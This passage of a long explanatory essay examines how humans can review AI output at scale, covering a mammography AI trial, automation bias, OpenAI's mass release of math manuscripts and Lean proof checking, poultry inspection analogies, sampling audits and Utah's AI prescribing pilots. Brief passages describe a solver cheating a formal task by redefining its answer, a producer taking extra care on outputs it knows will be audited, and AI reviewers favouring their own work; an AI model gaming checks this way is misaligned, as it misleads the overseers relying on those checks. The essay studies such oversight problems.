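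Most of the improvement comes from the cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Since the groups were almost the same size, the control group probably contained many similar cancers that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. If it also had 420 cancers in total, standard double reading found only 62 percent of them. A count of interval cancers therefore includes the missed cancers that soon cause symptoms, but not the slow ones that doctors find at a later screening or never find.

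### Why it resembles a pre-sorted chicken line

Plant employees sort the chickens first so that one federal inspector can replace four. Similarly, Transpara sorts the scans first so that one radiologist instead of two can read most women's scans.

But plant employees discard suspect birds, whereas Transpara discards nothing and sends suspicious scans to more people. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the scans that had two readers, so in those scans they were no longer searching for something very rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the scans from the reading list would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Putting high-risk scans on a separate list raises the share on that list far more.

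Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected readers to miss fewer cancers when they knew cancer was common in a group of scans, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting may subconsciously change a radiologist's threshold. The danger is in the low-risk list, where a radiologist who expects to find nothing may overlook a cancer and no second reader will check the scan.

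MASAI's evidence is much better than FSIS's because the trial randomly assigned how radiologists would read each woman's scan, which avoids the selection bias in the poultry data. Missed cancers also often appear later in the regional cancer registry, while no similar record exists for missed birds.

Radiologists also decide how long to spend on each scan. In MASAI, most scans had one reader instead of two, and that reader did not have to work faster.

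Like the poultry pilot, however, the trial tested several changes together. It combined risk scores, marks on the image and the removal of the second reader, so it can't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found in the low-risk group.

### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw a suggested rating beside each scan, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. If correct suggestions improved accuracy, these drops overstate how much wrong suggestions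 reduced it compared with reading unaided.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the UK's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial system. For the 14 cancers the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

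Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cases, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47. This drop was small compared with the loss of sensitivity, so the readers may still have looked at many of the cancers and, with no mark there, decided they were harmless.

On the 14 healthy scans that the system had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such scan, on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive unaided and two did with AI. The system's marks on that scan carried suspicion scores of 35 percent or less, which may have reassured the readers. Readers thus became less willing to recall women in both kinds of case. Everyone read with AI in the second round, so some of that shift could have come from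 the order of the rounds.

Categorising a scan correctly doesn't always protect the patient either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees then followed a wrong AI estimate when choosing what to do next.

These experiments used far more AI errors than readers would normally meet. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the system had missed 14 of 40 cancers. Let *m* be the share of cancers that an AI system misses. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points for those cancers, it must rise by at least

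32 × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

percentage points for the others to make up the loss. With *m* at 35 percent, as in the experiment, the necessary gain is 17 points. With *m* at 10 percent, it is less than four. A system can therefore mislead experienced readers badly on the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an experiment with 150 scans, half of them with cancer, readers were more accurate on average with AI.

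MASAI measured the net effect. If the scores led radiologists to overlook cancers, many of those cancers would have appeared as interval cancers in the AI group. The radiologists also rejected many of the program's alarms. It flagged about the riskiest 1 percent of scans, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false. Of the first 490 women flagged, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have meant recalling up to 354 women without cancer instead of 53.

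Radiologists who rejected the program's false alarms may still have been less independent when it gave a low score. To guard against this, the trial had them read each scan before seeing the program's marks, though they already knew the score. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading the scan before opening the AI output the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer.

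### Whether clinicians lose skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for years might also become worse at working without it. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could encourage over-reliance. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible polyps, which are growths that may become cancerous.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, discusses a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI came into use. Because the study compared two periods, a change in patients or workload could also have contributed.

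Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the first and last phases hardly differed after adjustment for differences between patients.

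The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced group. The Polish fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent multiplied the odds of detection by 0.73, which is just below the estimated Norwegian range of 0.76 to 1.12 for these doctors. But the studies measured detection differently, and the Norwegian doctors used AI for months rather than years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also finds the evidence reassuring.

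In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read both groups' scans. If AI had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, making AI-supported screening look better by comparison. The detection rate shows no sign of this, since standard reading found about five cancers per 1,000 women in the clinic before the trial and 5.0 during it. However, the women were screened over only 20 months, and the radiologists kept practising without AI throughout.

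### Where the result may not apply

All the reading took place at one hospital unit in Malmö, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards.

Results elsewhere are mixed. A US study by Ambinder and colleagues, reported by AuntMinnie, compared 24,520 screening scans read with a later version of Transpara against 21,630 read before its introduction and found no significant benefit. The clinic already had only one person read each scan, so there was no second reading to cut, and it used a different, three-dimensional type of scan. Another study, summarised in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), found that AI helped general radiologists but made no significant difference to breast specialists.

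Experience with older software is another reason for caution. Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to confirm the expected benefit. MASAI's randomised evidence is stronger than the evidence behind that adoption, but it applies to one version of one program, and developers keep updating these systems.

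### More scans without hurried readers

At MASAI's rates, the same number of readings would cover about 80 percent more women than under standard double reading, with higher sensitivity and the same specificity. Higher throughput therefore does not have to weaken review. The gain came from skipping second readings that would rarely have found anything, and nobody had to read faster.

MASAI did not test the fourth premise, that reviewers miss more when they have too little time. Unlike the small pilot with CT scans, it did not vary the radiologists' pace, and it did not measure their reading time. AI may even lengthen a reading. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. If every reading in MASAI's AI group had taken proportionally longer, total reading time would still have fallen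 by about 24 percent. The trial did not test what happens when a hospital uses that saving to set higher quotas for its radiologists.

Some researchers have gone further and removed human readers from low-risk scans. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which radiologists did not read about two-thirds of the scans. For those women, the screening finds only the cancers that the program finds, and the interval cancers among them would show how many it misses.

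## Mathematics: hundreds of AI-written proofs released at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased AI models, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

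OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on roughly one in 11. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

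Two months earlier, the company had published only ten results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes that release as 249 pages long, with a proof of each result in code that a computer could check. In October, only about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with any such code.

OpenAI alone decided how much to publish. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, describes a protest by a group of professional mathematicians. They said mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the release a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company.

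### How much refereeing it would take

Before publishing a paper, journals normally ask specialists, called referees, to check it. OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own online repository, so no editor had to find referees for them.

If one referee had spent a 40-hour week on each manuscript, the whole release would have taken 28,880 hours, or 145 mathematicians refereeing about five papers each. That is 78 hours per problem, compared with the model's three. The 40-hour figure is invented, and it is probably too low for the longest papers. One manuscript runs to 199 pages, which would leave 12 minutes a page. The referees would also have to specialize in the right fields, some of which have few specialists.

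Manuscripts can wait, as pull requests can, and no law requires anyone to read them. More papers make the queue longer without forcing referees to read faster. The danger is that other work comes to depend on papers nobody has checked. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions, which relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 86 percent. In October, one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers through the same kind of dependence.

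OpenAI set up its own revision procedure after consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. It has also promised to fund workshops on major AI results. By October 9, it had revised another 14 manuscripts, according to 金融界. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

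Outsiders have checked the proofs that interest them. In October the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a prediction that people would eventually read the proofs and fix them where necessary, but that it would take time. The mathematician also found most of the papers hard to read, even for experts.

### How a proof checker works

The code that came with some manuscripts is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", meaning that no mathematician can personally verify every result they use.

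For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first writes the claim as code, using a definition of "even" as twice some whole number. The author then proves it by writing the two numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*) and is therefore even.

Lean expands this into a longer chain of elementary steps, each of which names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. For the step from 2*a* + 2*b* to 2(*a* + *b*), it confirms that the step matches the distributive law. If the author had written 2(*a* − *b*), the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel checks every line equally thoroughly, while a tired referee could miss a wrong sign on page 150.

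Whether a person or a language model wrote the proof doesn't matter, because only Lean's kernel has to be reliable. An author can still leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption, but Lean can list these for the reader. A proof with neither gives a stronger guarantee than software tests can.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, notes that Lean has had such a bug and could well have more. One protection is to run the proof through a second kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that authors can export their proofs for independent checking.

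Checking a proof by computer can require a lot of computing. When Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the company asked Buzzard to look at it. His machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A person reading at the 400 lines an hour recommended for reviewing software would have needed 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

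### Whether the code states the right theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the mathematicians meant. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. His deliberately faulty version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

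That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author restricted the theorem to positive numbers but accidentally added the condition *a* = *b*. The result would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept it, although it would cover only a tiny part of Fermat's theorem.

The amount a person has to read to rule this out varies enormously. The 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Other formal statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. One is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups,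 which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. Another is the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that somebody has stated formally. The table uses line counts from Leech and colleagues and the Xena Project, and the recommended pace for software review.

| Theorem | Code to read for the statement | Time at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No zeta zeros above 7/8 | 9 lines | 81 seconds |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | 14 hours |
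| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines | More than 25 hours |

These times are probably too short, since a subtle definition takes longer to judge than a line of ordinary code. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the exceptional groups in the classification. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A careless mistake in such a statement would usually make it false, and so impossible to prove.

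Writing good formal statements also takes skill. For the Xena Project's *The Annals Challenge*, a team of postdoctoral researchers formalised the statements, but not the proofs, of 50 recent theorems from a leading journal, and had to write many new definitions.

If experts write the statement before anyone attempts the proof, a solver can't quietly change it. Rute (2025) reported on a Lean forum that one colleague wanted every open problem in its own file, so that changed statements and extra assumptions would be obvious. Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, describes a tool that automates such comparisons. It also describes a way to cheat when a solver has to supply part of the statement. Suppose the task is to fill in an answer *X* and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to *X*. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could define *X* as the Riemann hypothesis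 itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to Reservoir, these solutions therefore need an additional check, possibly by a person.

### Errors in papers with and without code

All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean code. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI had warned its unformalised results might contain errors. But the withdrawals are weak evidence about the relative error rates of manuscripts with and without code, because a single mistake caused all three. About 55 percent of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake occurring at random would probably have been in that group anyway.

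The known problems with the other manuscripts concern what the Lean code covers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

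Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. The theorem can still be right. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have little doubt that it is, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

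Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal code. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from deciding whether a particular nine-line statement is correct.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the same gap on a smaller scale, in a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.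 OpenAI's papers present infinitely many, so readers still have to check that broader claim.

The next table estimates the refereeing load for the October release. Subtracting Buzzard's proportion of 38 in 290 from the roughly 325 manuscripts with code leaves about 280 whose code proves the main theorem. The two hours for checking a statement and the 40 hours for a full reading are invented figures.

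| Manuscripts | Number | What a person checks | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code proves the main theorem | 280 | Statement, definitions and assumptions | 2 | 560 |
| Code covers less, or no code | 442 | The whole argument | 40 | 17,680 |

The total is 18,240 hours, 37 percent less than without any code, and nearly all of it is spent on the second group. With complete code for every manuscript, the total would be 1,444 hours. The time people have for each proof would then no longer limit how many they can safely accept as correct, because the kernel checks every inference at any volume. People would still have to check the statements, and a hurried reader could miss a wrong definition just as an inspector can miss a diseased bird.

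According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not finished the necessary checks on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. An audit could start with a random sample of 60 of the 290 formal theorems. If experts found that all 60 matched the intended results, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the 290 were mismatched.

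### What people want besides correctness

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that even correct proofs can overload mathematics. In their view, a theorem becomes part of mathematics when people read it, criticise it and use it, and people have limited attention for this. They call the October release industrial pollution. That is too sweeping if mathematicians can choose which results to study. Many of the results also answer questions that people had asked for decades. But choosing takes attention too, especially when the papers are hard to read.

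Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a more moderate position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards that belief as essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself.

A correctness check is more useful when people doubt the result. Avigad and colleagues think the check mattered for the fluid-flow result, because few people could follow the written proof. They expect Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. In another case, a group of mathematicians was working on a formal proof about packing spheres when a company used AI to finish it. The group found the company's code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and wrote their own, also with help from AI.

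Someone also has to turn a correct proof into one that people can learn from. theHigherGeometer called doing this for an AI-written proof of more than 100 pages "a monumental and thankless effort", and thought OpenAI's staff should do it. AI may take over some of this work. One reader of the October release asked Claude for a clearer version of one of the papers and got one, though anyone relying on the new version would need to know that it still matches the original proof.

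## Who sets the pace, and which rules protect review

OpenAI alone chose how many mathematics manuscripts to publish, but referees could take as long as they liked over each one. Reviewers who have to clear everything in a fixed working day don't have that freedom. If *n* reviewers each work *H* hours on a total of *V* items, then

time per item = *n* × *H* ÷ *V*.

The producer can lower this figure by raising *V*, and the reviewers' employer can lower it by cutting *n*. If volume rises by 25 percent and the staff shrinks by 11 percent, the time per item falls by 29 percent. The rise in volume alone would reduce it by 20 percent, and the staff cut alone by 11 percent.

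### Fewer inspectors at FSIS

FSIS lost 786 people, or 11 percent of its staff in key inspection and veterinary jobs, between January 2025 and June 2026 (Zaks, 2026, *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk*). The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the total amount of work stayed the same.

| Job | Main work | Staff lost | Share of staff lost | Extra work for each person left |
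|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food inspectors | Inspect animals, carcasses and processed products | 463 | 56% | 127% |
| Public health veterinarians | Supervise food inspectors and make veterinary judgements | 177 | 27% | 37% |
| Consumer safety inspectors | Check plants' HACCP plans, sanitation and labels | 106 | 2% | 2% |
| Compliance investigators | Investigate suspected violations | 40 | 28% | 39% |

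The 56 percent doesn't mean that more than half the places on slaughter lines are empty. Many food inspectors may have worked on products such as ground beef, and some may have moved into one of the other three jobs, though such moves can't explain the fall in the total.

A plant can't lawfully run a line without its online inspector, so a shortage is more likely to reduce a plant's operating hours or the work FSIS does away from the line. FSIS lost few of its consumer safety inspectors, who check hygiene and records. But if it sends some of them to lines that lack a food inspector, it will weaken the offline checks it relies on to justify a shorter look at each bird.

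### Load per person and line speed

A faster line needn't overload anyone if the plant adds enough people. The best evidence for this is the injury study that FSIS commissioned after the union sued over the poultry waivers. In that study, the *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (PULSE), Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) examined 1,047 workers at 11 NPIS plants running at 140 to 175 birds a minute. They scored the strain on each worker's hands and arms against a recommended limit and recorded the piece rate, the number of birds or parts the worker handled per minute.

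Strain exceeded the limit for 81 percent of the workers. It rose with piece rate but not with the speed of the gutting line. Piece rate had little or no connection to that speed because it depended mainly on the speed of the worker's own line and on how many colleagues shared the job.

The link is with the risk that the researchers calculated. About 40 percent of workers reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the previous year, but that share didn't vary with line speed or piece rate. Workers in the worst pain may have left their jobs before the researchers arrived.

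The faster plants' injury records are less reassuring. The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026) covers 135 NPIS plants, 44 of which received waivers to run faster. Those 44 reported more injuries per worker than the others in every year from 2017 to 2023. But in 2017 only the former pilot plants could run above 140 birds a minute, so unless they accounted for that year's whole gap, something besides the waivers contributed to it.

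Repetitive motion accounted for about 17 percent of all production workers' injuries at waiver plants and about 8 percent elsewhere. The figures in the department's summary, 52.8 and 33.6 percent, are higher because they are shares of overexertion injuries only, as its tables show. The department had no data on line speed or piece rate, so it could not test whether a higher load per worker explained the difference.

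The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker Safety* stresses that adequate staffing offset the risk from a higher piece rate. By the same reasoning, the load on each reviewer is a better warning sign than total output. At the software company that ordered twice as many code changes, the load per reviewer grew less than total output because more people were reviewing. An NPIS plant can't reduce the load on its single online inspector this way.

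### A cap on items per reviewer

The older chicken system, SIS, capped the load directly, at 35 birds a minute for each online inspector.

A similar rule for AI review would make the producer pay for reviewers in proportion to its output. Suppose a company's software writes 10,000 documents a day, each takes three minutes to review, and a reviewer can read for six hours a day. The company would need 84 reviewers, or 167 if it doubled its output.

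A cap on the number of items works only if the items stay about the same size. When the software company raised its output, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Under a cap of 20 pull requests a day, a reviewer could have faced 74 percent more code without anyone breaking the rule. A cap on lines would prevent that, but ten lines that handle passwords can need more attention than 500 lines of routine code.

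Caps also cost money. FSIS's middle estimate is that its 2026 poultry proposal would bring $386 million a year in benefits and $202 million in costs. By that estimate, keeping the cap of 140 birds a minute forgoes a net $184 million a year.

Delay can harm the people a review should protect. Cigna's software checked claims and paid 94 percent of them without waiting for a doctor. If a doctor had to read those claims too, under a strict daily limit, patients and their doctors would wait longer for money that nobody disputes. A cap can also stay in force after the method it was based on has changed. The limit of 35 birds a minute came from timing inspectors who worked on unsorted birds, so it may be too strict where sorting works well.

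The Netherlands is the only EU country with a fixed national line-speed limit, according to FSIS, and opponents of caps can cite this. But the Finnish plants that Törmä and colleagues visited kept up with fast lines by using more inspectors. Their example supports removing a cap on line speed only if the number of inspectors rises with the speed, so that the load on each inspector stays limited.

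In discussing the environmental effects of its proposal, FSIS also argues that sales, not the maximum line speed, determine how many birds a plant produces. If so, a faster plant finishes earlier. A plant with orders for 67,200 birds would need 6.4 hours at 175 a minute instead of eight hours at 140, but the inspector would have a fifth less time for each bird.

### The power to slow or stop

Unlike a fixed cap, an inspector in charge can slow the line in response to a bad flock or a careless crew. FSIS treats this power as one reason plants no longer need to meet the waiver criteria before they speed up. Its 2026 proposal would clarify that the inspector in charge may slow operations at any point in the slaughter process, not only where the online inspector stands.

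It is unclear how often inspectors use the power. As in its account of the hog trials, FSIS gives no count where it makes this argument. Even if it did, a low count could mean either that plants rarely lose control or that inspectors rarely intervene.

Inspectors have several reasons to hesitate before seeking a slower line. If a line slows from 175 to 140 birds a minute for an hour, the plant processes 2,100 fewer birds, which its managers will notice at once. Someone might catch a few defects that would otherwise have been missed, but nobody can tell which ones. The online inspector, who experiences the pace, must also persuade the inspector in charge to order a lower speed. With 27 percent fewer veterinarians to supervise inspectors, the inspector in charge may have less time to come and look.

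PULSE offers indirect evidence that people in these plants often keep problems to themselves. Among workers with moderate to severe work-related pain, 44 percent had told neither their supervisor nor the plant's nurse about it. Federal inspectors don't depend on the plant for their wages, so they may speak up more readily.

An automatic trigger removes the need for anyone to object. In Claude Code's auto mode, after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, the user goes back to approving actions one by one. An insurer could program its system to stop issuing denials whenever the average review time fell below a set minimum. Someone would still have to choose the minimum and make sure the insurer couldn't switch the trigger off.

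### Random samples with thorough checks

A company can also check a few outputs properly instead of glancing at all of them. If a share *p* of the outputs is defective, the probability that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest defect rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

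If a sample of 300 outputs contains no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is just under 1 percent. This limit hardly depends on how many outputs the company produces, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million outputs as for 10,000. This makes sampling especially useful when the producer controls the volume.

| Outputs checked, none defective | Defect rate is probably below | Chance of including a defect that affects 1 output in 10,000 | Hours at ten minutes each |
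|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% | 17 |
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 167 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 5,000 |

A clean sample gives almost no protection against one rare, severe error. Suppose a program writes 100,000 prescriptions and one of them would kill the patient. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Even if reviewers found no errors in the sample, the 100,000 prescriptions could plausibly contain almost 1,000 lesser mistakes.

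The calculation assumes that the checkers find every defect in the sample. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that the producer does not know in advance which outputs the checkers will choose, because a producer that knew could take more care over those.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using a mixture of full review and sampling for prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

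- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

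The early stages can detect a system that is often wrong. If the doctors disagreed with exactly five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla would meet the target, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10 percent. If none of the first 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable evidence for acne treatment, which the company chose partly because it considers the treatment low-risk, but it would be weak evidence for a drug with dangerous side effects.

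A 10 percent sample is too small when there are few patients and expensive when there are many. At 100 prescriptions a month, the doctor would check only ten, and even if all ten were clean, the defect rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. At 100,000 a month, doctors would have to check 10,000, which at ten minutes each would take about ten doctors working full time. If Nolla didn't hire enough doctors, they would have less time for each case. Checking 300 cases a month, or all of them if there were fewer, would give steadier evidence at a predictable cost.

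Another weakness of the agreement target is that the doctors review a prescription the AI has already written. The mammography experiments found that a wrong suggestion can bias even experienced readers towards the same answer. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

Utah set stricter targets for another company, Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals. The AI must pass patients with signs of suicidality or mania to a clinician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement between the doctor and the AI must exceed 98 percent. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, with a target above 99 percent, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

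Doctors on the state's licensing board have objected to an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension since January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), defending such agreements as controlled tests of safety.

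The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a real loss if doctors would otherwise read each case carefully, but a smaller one if they would otherwise sign thousands of prescriptions in batches, as Cigna's medical directors signed denials. A doctor who has ten minutes for each sampled case can at least measure how often the system is wrong, though this review doesn't protect patients outside the sample until the results lead to a change.

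### Planted errors

Sampling measures the producer's error rate, but measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires knowing where the errors are. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if they flag it, and reports a miss if they let the bag through. Supervisors can then calculate each screener's sensitivity, a figure FSIS doesn't have for its online inspectors.

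An insurer could mix claims that independent doctors have judged payable in with real proposed denials, and count how many its medical directors stop. If a director stopped 80 out of 100, the true share of wrongful denials that director catches would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent. Repeating the test at different caseloads would show where that share starts to fall, giving a regulator a better basis for a caseload cap than a round number.

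Reviewers mainly get better at finding the kinds of mistake that are planted, as Becker and colleagues found with planted search targets. Writing a convincing mistake into a legal argument takes an expert, whereas adding a weapon to an X-ray image is easy. If the planted mistakes look different from the ones the AI makes, reviewers may learn to spot the tests. The company being tested has a reason to plant easy mistakes, so an outside body should choose them. Someone must also remove any planted mistakes that reviewers miss before those mistakes do harm.

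### Automated reviewers

Another AI model can check every output at any volume and leave the doubtful ones for people to review. The classifier in Claude Code works this way, and automated reviewers did much of the extra work at the software company.

AI models' judgement is less dependable on work that has no clear right answer. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

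A model that rates its own weaker draft higher may still catch a wrong dose or a broken formula, so this result doesn't measure how often an automated reviewer misses errors. But it is a reason not to let a model approve its own work where quality is a matter of judgement. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and a reviewing model normally catches 80 percent. If 30 of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer can catch only 80 percent of the other 70, which is 56. Running the same reviewer again won't catch those 30.

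A company can reduce the overlap between an AI reviewer and the model it checks by using a reviewer from a different developer and hiding who or what wrote each output. It should also have people check a random sample of what the reviewer approves, because models from different developers can still share mistakes. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel avoids the problem by applying fixed rules, but few kinds of work have rules that determine whether an answer is right.

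### What European law requires

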